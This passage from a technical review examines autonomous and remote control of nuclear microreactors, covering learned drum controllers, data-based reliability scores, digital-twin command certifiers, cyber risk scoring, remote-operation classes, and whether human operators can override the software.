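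Other proofs deal with continuous behaviour. In one method, Lyapunov analysis, the analyst looks for a quantity V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and never increases. For example, if a controller makes a temperature error e shrink at the rate ke, with k positive, then V = e² changes at the rate −2ke², so the error can only get smaller. Ramuhalli and Cetiner, who mention this method, warn that finding V can be difficult even for a simple system, and much more so for a large one.

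Farber (2023), in *Can We Use Machine Learning to Control Nuclear Power Plants?*, notes that learned control has no record of verifiable stability. He proposes using conventional methods for direct control and confining machine learning to a supervisory layer. Under this arrangement, a learned supervisor could still give a stable controller an unsafe target. Oak Ridge's plan instead puts the hand-written, provable software in the supervisory layer.

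### From plan to demonstration

In 2019, the proofs were still a goal. *Development of a Supervisory Control System as a Transition Technology*, Fortier's 2025 MIT thesis, which Cetiner advised, presents a general supervisor of this kind. Fortier adapted it to simulators of conventional water-cooled reactors because no simulators of advanced reactors were available for operational testing. The supervisors carried out operating procedures successfully. In a short abstract, Fortier (2025) also reports a demonstration using the systems and procedures of MIT's research reactor.

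According to the abstract, such a system "leaves nothing to chance and is the more reliable operator". This is plausible when the task is to follow a written procedure, since the software will not skip a step. It does not follow when the plant is in a condition the procedure doesn't cover, because a human operator might notice the mismatch.

At Oak Ridge, Cetiner and Ramuhalli relied on the separate reactor protection system for the reactor's safety, not on the proofs, and used interlocks to keep the supervisor from interfering once a scram had begun. The laboratory has since combined the programme with two others on manufacturing and nuclear materials, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Transformational Challenge Reactor Program*.

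### Michigan's learned drum controller

Nobody can list a learned controller's moves this way, so its developers rely mainly on simulation. In *Multistep Criticality Search and Power Shaping in Microreactors with Reinforcement Learning*, Radaideh, Tunkle and colleagues at the University of Michigan and their partners modelled a reactor that produces 4 megawatts of heat for four years. The reactor has twelve control drums, and those in each sixth of the core turn together, so the controller chooses six angles.

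The researchers ran 750 detailed physics calculations, 250 each for fresh, two-year-old and four-year-old fuel. They used the core's symmetry to turn each set of 250 into 3,000 data points, and trained one neural network per fuel age to predict k and the power in each sector. They then trained the controller on these networks.

In each round of training, the controller set the drums once for each fuel age. Its basic score, or reward, was

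r = 1 / (f₁ + f₂ + f₃)

where f₂ is the distance of k from 1, and f₁ and f₃ are two measures of how unevenly the six sectors share the power. A controller could have scored well on average by mastering only the easiest fuel age. To prevent this, the researchers took the mean of the scores so far and subtracted their standard deviation. Scores of 500 and 500 then give 500, but scores of 1,000 and 200 give only 600 − 400 = 200.

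They compared two learning methods, advantage actor-critic (A2C) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). Both train one part of the program to choose actions and another to estimate how good a situation is. PPO also limits how far the controller's behaviour can change in a single update. In the table, the tilt ratio is the highest sector power divided by the average, and its limit is 1.02.

| Fuel age | PPO: distance from critical | PPO: tilt ratio | A2C: distance from critical | A2C: tilt ratio |
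|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 2 pcm above | 1.003 | 8 pcm above | 1.006 |
| 2 years | 7 pcm below | 1.002 | About 500 pcm below | 1.027 |
| 4 years | 0 pcm | 1.003 | 2 pcm below | 1.003 |

With two-year-old fuel, A2C missed both targets, although it had trained on the same task for the same number of steps. A good result for one fuel age therefore did not guarantee one for another.

PPO's figures look more precise than they are. The neural networks used in place of the reactor had an average error of about 80 pcm in k, and the researchers do not report checking the chosen angles in the detailed simulation. The reactor could easily be 80 pcm from critical when the networks predict it is within 10 pcm. In the earlier drum example, an extra 80 pcm pushed the core past its temperature limit.

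The study also does not compare the program with a conventional controller. Radaideh and colleagues acknowledge that the program learned what any nuclear engineer already knows, that symmetric drum angles balance the power. The program chose angles in whole degrees from 0 to 180, so if all six are equal, there are only 181 settings for each fuel age, and a computer could try them all. The result is a reasonable first step. It shows that reinforcement learning can find a known kind of answer, but not that it controls a reactor better than existing methods.

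### Which hazards did the simulation test?

The 2024 study tested for two undesirable conditions, a core too far from critical and an uneven spread of power, at three fuel ages. It left out:

- noisy, late or false sensor readings
- a drum that jams or moves slowly
- limits on how fast the drums can turn and add reactivity
- changes in temperature or in demand
- fuel ages between the three that the researchers modelled.

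Each training round began with random values for k and the sector powers, but the best drum angles depended only on the fuel's age, so a controller could earn the highest score while ignoring every other input. Adding noise to the readings would therefore have revealed little on its own. A meaningful test needs situations where the right action depends on the readings, such as a change in demand or a stuck drum.

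Chen and Ray made a more demanding comparison in 2022, using a simulated boiling-water reactor. A learned controller handled changed plant parameters and outside disturbances better than one designed by an established robust-control method.

The Michigan group has since moved on to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several learned controllers act together. The programme of the American Nuclear Society's *14th Nuclear Plant Instrumentation and Control & Human-Machine Interface Technology* (2025) conference lists a paper by Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues on using it in microreactors. Dividing control this way can create a new hazard. Suppose six controllers each turn their own drums, and the core needs 60 pcm more reactivity. If each controller tries to supply all of it, the core gets 360 pcm. Training the controllers together can teach them to share the correction, but a test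 should also include a drum that jams while the other controllers compensate.

At the same conference, Abdulraheem, Choi and colleagues presented a microreactor controller that uses sliding-mode control, a conventional method. Engineers write an equation that links the error to its rate of change, and the controller pushes the reactor towards states that satisfy it. They can calculate, at least in a model, how large a disturbance the controller will tolerate, so it would make a good baseline for a learned controller.

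### Idaho's reliability score

Simulation results show how a controller performed on chosen cases. Operators would also like to know whether to trust the output they have just received. To help assess this, Shorthill and colleagues developed Data Auditing for Reliability Evaluation (DARE), which compares the current readings and the learned model's prediction with the nearest examples in the training data. They tested DARE on a simple version of NAMAC's diagnosis twin, which estimates the fuel temperature from the sodium's flow and temperature.

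The score for each prediction is

r = Q × (K₁ + K₂ + ... + K_N) / N

Q is the model's accuracy on its training data, and N is the number of nearby examples that the analyst wants as support. Each K measures how closely one example resembles the present case, from 1 for an exact match down towards 0. With the default settings, the formula for K simplifies to

K = 0.2^(2d)

where d is the distance to the example, divided by an "interpolation length" that the analyst chooses. A longer length means more trust in predictions far from any example.

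Suppose the length is 20°C and the three nearest examples match the present flow and sodium temperature, but their fuel temperatures differ from the prediction by 2, 4 and 6 degrees. K is then 0.72, 0.53 and 0.38. If Q is 1, the score is their average, 0.54. With a threshold of 0.5, the software accepts the prediction. If all three examples were 10 degrees away, the score would be 0.2, and the software would reject the prediction and switch to a method that does not rely on learned data.

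Shorthill and colleagues trained the twin on 125 simulated pump accidents and tested it on three sets of 255 others, with 510,000 predictions per set. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the simulated fuel temperature. The main test used lengths of 20 degrees and 20 kilograms per second, three nearby examples and a threshold of 0.5.

| Test accidents | Wrong predictions without DARE | Wrong predictions accepted with DARE | Correct predictions rejected |
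|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 16% | 0 | 11% |
| Hotter fuel | 21% | 0 | 60% or 68% |
| Colder fuel | 24% | 0 | 46% |

DARE blocked every wrong prediction, but it also blocked many correct ones. The results for hotter and colder fuel are less certain because the published tables conflict. For hotter fuel, one table lists 108,590 wrong predictions without DARE, while another lists none among the predictions DARE rejected. The last column gives two percentages for hotter fuel, one for each version. For colder fuel, the twin has a perfect score without DARE in one table and 121,195 wrong predictions in another.

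DARE's rejection of every wrong prediction also depended on the chosen lengths. When the researchers tuned the lengths to 26.8 kilograms per second and 22.8 degrees, DARE accepted no wrong predictions on the training accidents but about 500 on similar new accidents. They recommend shorter lengths than the tuned ones, to leave a margin for error.

In another simulation, a sodium thermometer drifted upwards by 0.1 degrees per second during an accident. DARE rejected all 1,310 wrong predictions, along with 376 of the 691 correct ones. This drift moved the readings away from the training data, but a false reading that resembled a different accident in that data could still get a high score.

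### Is the score a probability?

Shorthill and colleagues set Q to 1 for the tests, so the score r measured only similarity to the training data. They call r an instantaneous success rate, but a score of 0.5 does not mean that half of such predictions are right. In one accident with hotter fuel, DARE rejected 92 percent of the correct predictions, and many of these had scores near zero.

They also tried to turn the scores into a long-term reliability figure. If Q is 1 and the average score is 0.95, a standard formula gives the reliability after u predictions as

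R = e^(−0.05u)

This falls to 37 percent after 20 predictions. Shorthill and colleagues object that software does not wear out with use, and suggest a constant reliability of 95 percent. But the falling figure can also represent the growing chance of at least one error. If each prediction has an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of 20 correct ones in a row is about 36 percent. Real errors tend to come in clusters, so neither figure gives the chance of a year without a dangerous error.

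DARE assumes that a model's training data determine what it can do and that its internal design matters little. It also applies only to models without memory, which excludes the recurrent digital twins that NAMAC's developers adopted in 2021. Shorthill and colleagues add that DARE would needlessly restrict a model that has learned the underlying physics and performs well outside its training data.

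*GURU* warns that a learned model's confidence shares the model's blind spots. DARE avoids part of this problem because it checks the training data instead of using the network's confidence. But it cannot detect errors in the simulator that produced those data.

### Oak Ridge's risk-informed supervisor

Oak Ridge has also used probability to choose between actions. *First-of-a-Kind Risk-Informed Digital Twin for Operational Decision Making* (2025), by researchers at Oak Ridge, the University of Tennessee and GE Research, describes a supervisor that updates its risk model as the plant's condition changes. For each option, it calculates the probability that the plant will stay away from the limits that trigger a scram. A physical simulation then checks the options. The supervisor selects one and either sends the command or informs an operator.

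As an invented example, a feedwater pump is failing and the supervisor has two options. It can start a backup pump, which has a 95 percent chance of starting, and open a valve that works 99 percent of the time. Or it can lower the power, which requires the rods and a second valve to work, each with a 99 percent chance. If the failures are independent, the chances of success are

backup pump: 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.94

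lower power: 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98

The supervisor ranks lowering the power first. If monitoring then shows that the second valve is sticking and has only a 90 percent chance of working, the score for that option falls to 0.89 and the backup pump becomes the better choice. The simulation still has to show that the backup pump would supply enough water in time.

These probabilities estimate whether equipment will carry out an option, whereas DARE's score indicates whether the training data support a prediction. A supervisor could use both, but multiplying 0.94 by a DARE score of 0.54 would not give a meaningful chance of success, because DARE's score is not a probability. Oak Ridge's calculation also treats a scram as a failure. A scram may be the best outcome when the plant is in an unfamiliar state, so the designer would need to include it among the options.

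### Using the evidence in a hazard analysis

In the earlier drum example, one unsafe control action is turning the absorbers away from the core after a coolant pump has stopped. If a finite-state supervisor has a "pump stopped" state, a proof can show that it never gives this command in that state. The last step of STPA helps by identifying causes of the unsafe action, such as a false pump signal, that the designer can add to the model before repeating the proof.

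Simulation can show how hot the core becomes if the pump signal arrives 30 seconds late, and whether a scram would come in time. Engineers can use these results to turn a vague scenario into a requirement, such as a maximum signal delay of 10 seconds. Even a thousand successful runs can't rule out a worse outcome from an untested combination of faults, such as a late signal and a jammed control drum.

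For a fault tree, the analyst needs the probability that the controller gives the unsafe command. Fault trees already use equipment probabilities like those in Oak Ridge's supervisor, but these don't include the chance that the software chooses the wrong action. Before using DARE's scores, the analyst would have to calibrate them, so that about 90 percent of the predictions that score about 0.9 are right. The analyst would then have to work out how often a wrong prediction leads to the unsafe command, and how often that happens while a pump is stopped. Until someone has measured those rates, it is safer to assume in the fault tree that the controller will give the unsafe command, and to check whether the reactor protection system can prevent damage without the controller's help.

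## What happens when the link to remote operators fails or is attacked?

A reactor with nobody on site depends on a link to the people who oversee it, and that link can fail even when the controller and sensors work. At a conventional plant, the miles of cable between the control room and the equipment all lie behind the plant's fence, but the link to a remote centre can't be protected that way. Ulrich, Oncken and colleagues (2023) argue in *Digital Twin Verification for Advanced Reactor Remote Operations* that a private network would cost too much, so operators would probably have to use networks run by other companies. They therefore assume that messages will sometimes arrive late, damaged or not at all, and that some may be false.

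### Commands that can survive a lost link

Ulrich and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory propose letting remote operators set only the reactor's overall state, such as its power, while an on-site controller makes each movement of the drums or valves.

The earlier drum example, in which the core warms by about 1 degree per second, shows why. Suppose a remote operator starts the drums turning at 690°C and plans to send a stop command ten seconds later, at 700°C. If the link fails before then and returns a minute after the drums started turning, the core reaches 750°C unless the reactor protection system scrams the reactor first. If the operator had sent "go to 700°C" instead, the on-site controller could have finished the change without the link.

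A target sent by remote operators can be out of date when it arrives. For example, they might command full power while both coolant pumps are running, but one pump might stop before the command reaches the reactor. A system at the site therefore has to check each command against the reactor's present state.

### Two digital twins and a certifier

Idaho's proposed check uses a digital twin at each end of the link. Culler, Oncken and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Analysis for Remote Operation of Microreactors*, describe how it would handle a command:

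1. An operator at the remote centre enters the command.
2. The twin at the centre predicts the state that would follow, and checks that it is safe for the equipment and the electricity grid.
3. The twin at the reactor makes the same check.
4. A server at the reactor, the certifier, compares the two answers. It forwards the command to the control system only if both twins approve.

Sensor readings travel the other way, to the operator. Each twin uses some of the sensor data to check whether the readings match its own prediction and the stored history. If the readings pass both twins' checks, a second certifier, at the centre, sends them to the operator's screen. If not, the screen shows an alert and the staff start looking for the cause.

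As an invented example, suppose the core is at 690°C and an operator asks for more power. If both twins predict 715°C, the command goes through. If a pump has stopped and the twin at the reactor predicts 740°C, the certifier blocks the command, even if an intruder has made the twin at the centre approve every command.

In 2023 this was still a plan. Ulrich and colleagues had models of test equipment that could predict its behaviour but could not yet control it accurately enough. They also had to work out how to update the digital twins as the reactor changed and keep them synchronized with it.

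Synchronising the twins matters because the one at the centre works from older data. Suppose the core is cooling by 1°C per second, the data take ten seconds to reach the centre, and a command would warm the core by 30°C. The twin at the reactor starts from the current 690°C and predicts 720°C, which is below the 725°C limit. The twin at the centre starts from the reading taken ten seconds earlier, 700°C, and predicts 730°C. The certifier therefore blocks a safe command, even though both twins model the physics correctly.

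### When both twins make the same mistake

A common cause failure could affect both twins. Suppose each twin wrongly approves 1 percent of unsafe commands. If their errors are independent, both approve 1 unsafe command in 10,000. Now suppose a tenth of each twin's errors come from a shared cause, such as a flaw in the simulator behind both models. The chance that both approve becomes

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

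or about 1 in 900. If the twins are exact copies that receive the same data, it is 1 in 100, and the second twin adds nothing except some protection against tampering with the first.

This is a problem for the designer because identical twins are the easiest to keep synchronized. Giving each twin a different subset of sensors would help when one thermometer is wrong, but it would not correct an error in the physics that both use. A developer could put a learned model at one end of the link and a simpler physics calculation at the other, but the two would disagree more often. False data can also mislead a learned twin, as in the Georgia Tech and Idaho experiment.

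### When the certifier blocks a correct command

Requiring both twins to agree makes it harder to get an unsafe command past the certifier but easier to block a safe one. If each twin independently rejects 1 percent of safe commands, the certifier blocks about 2 percent of them. The rate would probably be higher in an unfamiliar state, where the twins are least accurate and a person might have noticed something the twins cannot represent.

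The grid check can also block a good command. For example, an operator might suspect that a heat pipe has failed and try to halve the power. Both twins model the pipe as healthy. They predict that the core would be safe with or without the reduction, but that the town would lose half its electricity, so they reject the command.

Ulrich and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which automation acting on a faulty sensor overrode pilots who were trying to raise the nose. They conclude that the system must clearly tell an operator why it refused a command. An explanation would help the operator in the heat-pipe example understand the refusal, but the reactor would stay at full power unless there were also a way to bypass the certifier.

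The simplest remedy is to let commands bypass the digital twins when they lower the power or shut down the reactor. An intruder who reached the command system could then stop the reactor at will, so the owner would accept more outages in return for a dependable way to shut it down. This seems worthwhile where the core can cool itself after a shutdown.

The check on readings has a similar weakness. In a real accident, correct readings may not match either twin's prediction, and the operator would then get an alert when the measurements mattered most. Culler and colleagues do not say whether the raw readings would remain visible. The readings should stay on display, clearly marked as having failed the check.

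### How Idaho scored the risks

Culler and colleagues looked at accidents as well as attacks, and sorted them into five categories:

- **Physical failure** of the reactor or its controller, such as a broken component or a drifting sensor.
- **Communications failure**, such as an outage at the network provider or a faulty router.
- **Attack on communications**, in which someone blocks, alters, repeats or reads messages.
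- **Attack on an endpoint**, meaning one of the computers at either end, including misuse by an insider.
- **Accidental endpoint failure**, such as a bad software update, a human error or a fire alarm in the control room.

They gave each scenario two scores and multiplied them, so the highest possible risk is 25.

| Score | Likelihood | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Possible, but unlikely ever to happen | Needs attention, with no immediate effect on control or safety |
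| 2 | Likely at least once in 10 years | Needs rapid attention, with a delayed effect on control or monitoring |
| 3 | Likely at least once in 5 years | Needs immediate attention and affects remote monitoring and control |
| 4 | Likely at least once in 2 years | Needs immediate attention and may affect how the plant works |
| 5 | Likely at least once within a year | Needs someone on site immediately, with possible damage or safety effects |

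Before any protective measures, the scenarios scored between 2 and 20. None combined a very high likelihood with a very high consequence, but many scored towards the upper end for consequence. Where a scenario covered a range of cases, the researchers chose high scores to avoid understating the risk.

Culler and colleagues then applied cyber-informed engineering, which Idaho also used on MARVEL's engines. The first of its twelve principles is to start from the worst consequences and design them out, for example by letting gravity insert the control rods. Others include simplifying the design, dividing the network into zones, planning for recovery, and knowing what every digital device can do. They then rescored the scenarios and report notably lower risk scores, mainly because the consequences were less severe. They plot the new scores without giving a range or an average, and say that the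 remaining high-risk scenarios need more work.

### One scenario scored

The published charts show each scenario as an unlabelled dot, coloured by category, so readers cannot check individual scores. A conference presentation by Culler and colleagues lists 28 example scenarios but gives no scores. One is an outage at the network provider, and an illustrative score shows how much the scoring depends on judgement.

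Such an outage might happen every year at an isolated mine, so its likelihood score is 5. Its consequence score is 3 because it interrupts remote monitoring and control. The risk score is 5 × 3 = 15.

The owner could add a second link of a different kind. If each link is down for 1 percent of the year, or 88 hours, and their failures are independent, both would be down at once for less than an hour a year. The likelihood might then fall to 2 and the risk to 6. If the controller on site can also run the reactor safely for several days without instructions, the consequence might fall to 2 and the risk to 4.

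But a storm could disable both links. The reactor might also be designed to shut down whenever it loses contact, and in an Arctic winter someone might have to reach it quickly to restore heat. The consequence would then be 5, and with a single link the risk would be 25, higher than any score in the study. Analysts could therefore reasonably score this scenario anywhere from 4 to 25, depending on the design they assumed.

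Culler and colleagues note that the effects of an outage grow as it continues, but a single score can't reflect the difference between a ten-minute outage and a ten-day one.

### Is remote operation nearly as safe as local operation?

Culler and colleagues conclude that, with standard protective measures, the risk "does not dramatically increase compared to local operations". This may be true, but their scores do not test it. They scored remote operation before and after the measures, but not a reactor with its operators on site. A fair comparison would include the risks that remote operation removes, such as a mistake by a tired crew, as well as those it adds.

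The researchers describe the scoring as subjective and intended for ranking risks against each other, and say that independent experts reviewed it. It is useful for ranking, but multiplying likelihood by consequence can hide important differences. An event that happens every year with a consequence score of 2 gets 10 points, the same as an event that happens once in ten years and could damage the reactor. The first event is ten times as frequent, but its likelihood score is only two and a half times as high.

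It is also unclear how much the consequences fell and why. The presentation gives these examples of protective measures:

| Problem | Protective measure | What it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Lost data | A protocol that handles missing messages | Likelihood |
| A flood of unwanted traffic | A firewall that discards it | Likelihood |
| A slowed connection | Priority service from the provider | Likelihood |
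| Failure of a critical sensor | Backup sensors | Consequence |
| An intruder in the operator's display | Separate network zones and intrusion detection | Likelihood |
| An intruder in the centre's digital twin | Both twins must agree | Likelihood of success |
| An insider | Training, vetting and limited access | Likelihood |

Six of the seven sample protective measures reduce likelihood, although the paper attributes most of the improvement to reduced consequences. The full set may differ. The two-twin check is listed as a protective measure, but the paper also includes it in the system that the researchers scored at the start. If those scores ignored it, part of the improvement comes from counting a feature that was already in the design.

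Each score also covers only one reactor. Ulrich and colleagues expect the savings to grow as more reactors share a centre, and use 100 reactors as an example. Across a fleet of that size, an event that happens once every ten years at each reactor would happen about ten times a year.

An event at the centre would affect all 100 reactors at once. If a bad software update shut them all down and each needed a two-day visit from one of the owner's ten crews, the last reactor would restart after 20 days. Culler and colleagues acknowledge that sharing a centre would make the system more complex, but their scores do not cover a failure across a fleet.

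### Sandia's all-powerful intruder

The 2024 analysis treats the worst consequence, a loss of nuclear safety, as already "engineered out" because automatic controls at the site keep the reactor safe. Its scores therefore mainly cover the loss of monitoring, control and electricity. If the local controls were less effective than assumed, the most serious scenarios would need higher scores.

Sandia National Laboratories examined this kind of assumption. In *An Efficient Graded Approach for the Design of Secure Instrumentation and Control*, Maccarone, James and colleagues (2023) applied a three-tier analysis to a hypothetical heat-pipe microreactor. They based the main systems on public information about Westinghouse's eVinci, and the site layout and computer network on engineering judgement.

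In the first tier, the analyst assumes that an intruder controls every digital system and is limited only by the plant's physical design. If the design still prevents serious harm, that scenario needs no further analysis. Otherwise, in the second tier, the analyst looks for passive ways to deny the intruder access. In the third, the analyst adds active defences, such as monitoring, to stop an intruder who gets in from completing the attack.

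Maccarone and colleagues used the first three steps of STPA to find unsafe control actions, then studied three ways to misuse the control drums:

- **Too much power.** They proposed a voltage regulator to limit the speed of the motors, and physical stops to limit how far the drums can turn.
- **Too little power.** This would probably end in a safe shutdown, but an intruder could raise and lower the power repeatedly to wear out the heat pipes. Slowing the motors in both directions might delay a needed shutdown, so one option is a separate, faster motor for turning the power down.
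- **False drum positions.** The controller could be misled into leaving the drums where they add too much reactivity. Several position sensors of different kinds would make this harder.

They expected the emergency shutdown system to scram the reactor in the scenarios with too much power. But they judged that their design changes would only delay the effects of an attack, so all three scenarios needed the second tier.

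A delay is useful only if someone or something can respond in time. In the drum example, the core is 25 degrees below its limit, so an intruder has to add 50 pcm to reach it, which takes 25 seconds at 2 pcm per second. A regulator that slowed the drums to 0.1 pcm per second would extend this to about eight minutes, which is enough for an operator in a control room but not for someone who has to travel to the site. Allowing six hours for the journey would require drums so slow that an ordinary 10-degree rise took almost two and a half hours.

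A physical stop does not depend on a quick response. If it limited the drums to adding 40 pcm, the core in this simple example would settle at 720°C whatever the software commanded. But the drums have to turn further out as the fuel is used up, so someone would have to visit the reactor and move the stop. If a motor moved it under software control, the intruder could move it too.

In the second tier, Maccarone and colleagues found that their original network lacked passive protection against a skilled intruder, so they redesigned it with four security levels and kept the safety systems the most isolated. They did not carry out the third tier, which requires a more detailed design. Their study shows why a developer should examine the local safety controls before giving a remote-operation scenario a low consequence score, although it does not show that an attack would release radioactivity.

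### Five classes of remote operation

How much an intruder could do also depends on what the remote centre is allowed to do. *Proposed Classifications of Remote Operations for Nuclear Reactors* (Oncken, Chwasz and colleagues, 2025) divides remote operation into five classes, each of which includes the powers of the classes below it.

| Class | What the centre can do | Example | Feasible under present US rules? |
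|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive data | Monitor the plant's performance | Already in use |
| 2 | Choose from a list of approved commands | Set the power to 80, 90 or 100 percent | Possibly |
| 3 | Operate single items that do not affect safety | Start a pump in a non-safety water loop | Possibly |
| 4 | Operate equipment that affects safety indirectly | Move the control rods or drums | Probably not |
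| 5 | Operate safety equipment | Control the reactor protection system | Probably not |

Classes 4 and 5 are impractical mainly because the centre and the whole communication route would need as much protection as the equipment they control. A network provider's cables and towers could hardly meet that standard.

A remote shutdown command would be Class 2 if it started an approved program for normal shutdown, and Class 5 if it directly triggered the reactor protection system. The single command in the staffing scheme of Naranjo de Candido and colleagues would therefore be much easier to protect if it started a normal shutdown.

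### How an approved list works

In Class 2, the reactor never needs a remote command to remain safe. Engineers write and test a control program for each approved command. When a command arrives, its program checks the reactor's condition before starting and aborts if it cannot finish safely.

Oncken and colleagues suggest putting a simple electrical connection between the equipment that receives remote messages and the plant's control system. One pair of wires might carry only "on" or "off". Another might carry a current between 4 and 20 milliamps to represent a power setting. If 4 means zero and 20 means full power, the current for a power of P percent is

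I = 4 + 16 × P/100

A request for 90 percent power is then sent as a current of 18.4 milliamps. An intruder who controlled the sending device could request a different power level, but could not send software through the wires or use them to reach another computer. Westinghouse's AP1000, a large reactor already in operation, uses a similar connection between its ordinary control system and its safety equipment.

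They propose three further safeguards:

- A command given at the site overrides a remote one.
- Three separate controllers receive each remote command, and at least two must agree.
- Someone has to turn a physical key at the site before anyone can change the programs.

Voting among the three controllers protects against a fault in one of them, but not against a false command that reaches all three. The key prevents remote intruders from changing the programs, but it also means that every update needs a site visit. This would be expensive for a learned controller that needs frequent retraining.

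The approved list avoids some of the certifier's problems because engineers do most of the checking before the reactor runs. If every listed command is safe in every state, no dangerous command can get through, even if both digital twins are wrong. But safety in every state is hard to prove, so Oncken and colleagues expect the lists to be short. They think it would probably be unreasonable to try to prove that opening or closing a single valve is always safe.

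Commands that are safe individually can also be harmful in a series. A command to reduce power from 100 to 80 percent and another to return it to 100 might each pass every check, but alternating between them all day could wear out the reactor in the way Maccarone and colleagues describe. The list should therefore also limit how often and how quickly the power can change.

### Safe but without electricity

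Oncken and colleagues reviewed five past attacks on electricity and water systems. In Ukraine in 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 people for around six hours. In Muleshoe, Texas, in 2024, intruders changed settings at a water system, and a tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes. The researchers conclude that similar attacks on their Class 2 or Class 3 designs could have stopped a reactor's electricity but would not have threatened its safety. That conclusion depends on builders isolating the safety equipment as planned.

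The water utilities limited the damage by switching to manual operation. A microreactor with nobody on site could not do that until someone arrived, so an attack could leave a town without heat in the meantime, even if it never endangered the core. Culler and colleagues cite an NRC finding that urgent responses require a local crew, on site or nearby.

A reactor can depend on a link to outside computers even if no human operator uses it. Detailed simulations and the training of large models may need more computing power than a small site can provide. Oncken and colleagues treat it as remote operation when an autonomous controller receives its decisions from computers elsewhere. If those decisions act on equipment that affects safety, the protection would have to match Class 4 or 5. A developer can avoid this requirement by running the controller on site and using outside computers only for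 work that can wait.

### Could MARVEL run remotely?

Idaho has also applied the classes to its own test reactor. MARVEL will produce about 85 kilowatts of heat and 10 to 15 kilowatts of electricity, according to Nuclear News' *MARVEL team shares lessons learned through microreactor development* (2026). Its coolant system arrived at the test site in mid-September. The team expected a first chain reaction in December, according to gHale's *Safety Checks Approved for MARVEL Reactor* (2026). Full-power operation is planned for 2028.

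Oncken and Eggers (2026), in *Remote Operation Feasibility of the MARVEL Microreactor*, found that Class 3 is not an option for MARVEL. The reactor's control systems share a largely undivided network with no outside connection, and the facility is unlikely to let any external system connect to it digitally. A Class 2 design with simple electrical signals may be possible, but only if the remote centre is on the laboratory's own network. The centre could be elsewhere, such as in Idaho Falls.

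Oncken and Eggers think both classes might have been possible if the designers had planned for remote operation from the start. MARVEL also sits inside another reactor's building, so any change has to take that reactor into account. A commercial developer might not face the same restrictions, but it could face the same difficulty if it designed the network before planning for remote operation.

The result also limits a planned experiment. In March 2026, a month before the Idaho study, Beck and Lu (2026), in *MARVEL*, presented GE Vernova's plan to test remote control on the reactor. The company is interested in a remote backup control room for the BWRX-300, a much larger reactor than MARVEL. The plan has three stages:

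1. In 2026, test two-way wireless control on a full-scale mock-up, with a remote scram as the proposed command.
2. In 2027, begin tests on MARVEL with a one-way electrical signal.
3. In 2028, demonstrate two-way wireless control with MARVEL at full power.

Beck and Lu also plan to measure the effect of signal delays and compare satellite and mobile networks as backup routes. The results could replace some of the guesses in a risk score, such as how often a link fails and for how long.

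The third stage is hard to reconcile with Idaho's findings. Beck and Lu describe MARVEL's drums as a safety system but the drums' controllers as non-safety equipment, and say that remote control must not interfere with the safety function. Under Idaho's classes, direct remote control of the drums could still be Class 4. A more modest experiment could send a few approved power settings over a wired connection from Idaho Falls. It would not test a public wireless network, but the researchers could deliberately interrupt the link and see whether the reactor kept operating safely without it.

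## Can a person still take over, and who has the final say?

A working link does not guarantee that an operator can use it to stop the reactor. Suppose the controller at an unattended site is slowly overheating the core, and the reactor protection system has not yet reacted. A person could fail to stop it for any of four reasons:

- The command never arrives. Culler and colleagues include network outages and blocked messages in their risk scenarios for remote operation.
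- The software overrules the command. The certifier in Idaho's two-twin scheme can do this by design, and Ramuhalli and Cetiner leave room for it in their requirements.
- The person lacks the information or the skill to give the right command. Fleming, Nyre-Yu and Luxat (2020), in *Human Factors Considerations for Automating Microreactors*, raise this problem, as do two psychologists at the NRC, Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*.
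- Nobody can reach the reactor in time. Fleming and colleagues sort accidents by how soon someone has to act, and Hughes Green, Morrow and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Human Factors of Offsite Monitoring and Remote Operation*, describe a site that staff visit only when needed.

In STPA, all four would be causes of the same unsafe control action, a missing or late shutdown command, but they need different remedies. A second link helps when messages get lost, but not when an operator has misunderstood the fault.

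### Does the operator outrank the software?

Under Oak Ridge's 2019 requirements, an autonomous controller must accept operators' commands and "appropriately prioritize those commands along with other control decisions". This wording does not require the controller to put operators' commands ahead of other decisions, so it could comply by treating a person's order as one option among several and choosing another.

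Ramuhalli and Cetiner set three tests for a decision: whether it is safe, whether it can be achieved in time, and whether it meets demand. If an operator suspects a failed heat pipe and orders half power, the order may pass the first two tests but fail the third. The controller could then rank it below staying at full power.

Giving the operator absolute priority can also be dangerous, because someone who confuses two reactors could raise the power of the one with a stopped pump. The protection system would intervene only if a reading passed a trip limit. Below that limit, the operator's command would override the autonomous controller.

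One workable ranking would depend on what the command does:

| Situation | Who prevails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A reading has passed a trip limit | The protection system | It works independently of both the operator and the controller |
| A person orders lower power or a shutdown | The person | A needless shutdown usually costs only output |
| A person orders higher power | The software may refuse | A mistake could overheat the core |

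The second row needs an exception for plants like MARVEL, where the operator's command would also have to stop the engines to prevent overcooling. The operator also has to have such a command available. Oncken and Eggers think MARVEL could accept only pre-approved remote commands, so a remote operator could shut it down only if the approved list included a shutdown.

Fleming and colleagues reproduce a version of Sheridan's ten-level scale, published in 2000, in which a person's authority shrinks as the level rises. At level 5, the computer acts only if the person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto the action. At level 7, it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10, it ignores the person.

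If the link to a remote reactor fails, the computer does not act at level 5 because no approval arrives, but it goes ahead at level 6 because no veto arrives. Even with a good link, a 30-second veto window is of little use to an operator who needs two minutes to understand the proposal.

People can also compete with each other for control. Hughes Green and colleagues want a reliable way to establish and verify who is in charge when a remote centre and a local control room can both run the reactor. Morrow and Hughes Green warn that unclear responsibilities can lead to hesitation or conflicting actions at a critical moment.

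A handover is especially awkward if the link drops halfway through. Operators at the centre may think they have given up control while the local crew is still waiting for confirmation. Sending more messages can't fully solve this, because computer scientists have proved that two parties can never be certain of agreeing over a link that may lose any message. Oncken and colleagues propose a fixed rule that avoids the problem: the site overrides the centre, whether or not the operators there know about the local command.

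### Fewer chances to intervene, or less need?

Ramuhalli and Cetiner warn that more autonomy increases the risk from machine error and can leave people fewer chances to intervene. Stevens and colleagues cite their report but write that autonomy reduces the need for human intervention. That is a much more reassuring claim, because a reactor becomes more dangerous if people have fewer chances to intervene but still need to do so just as often.

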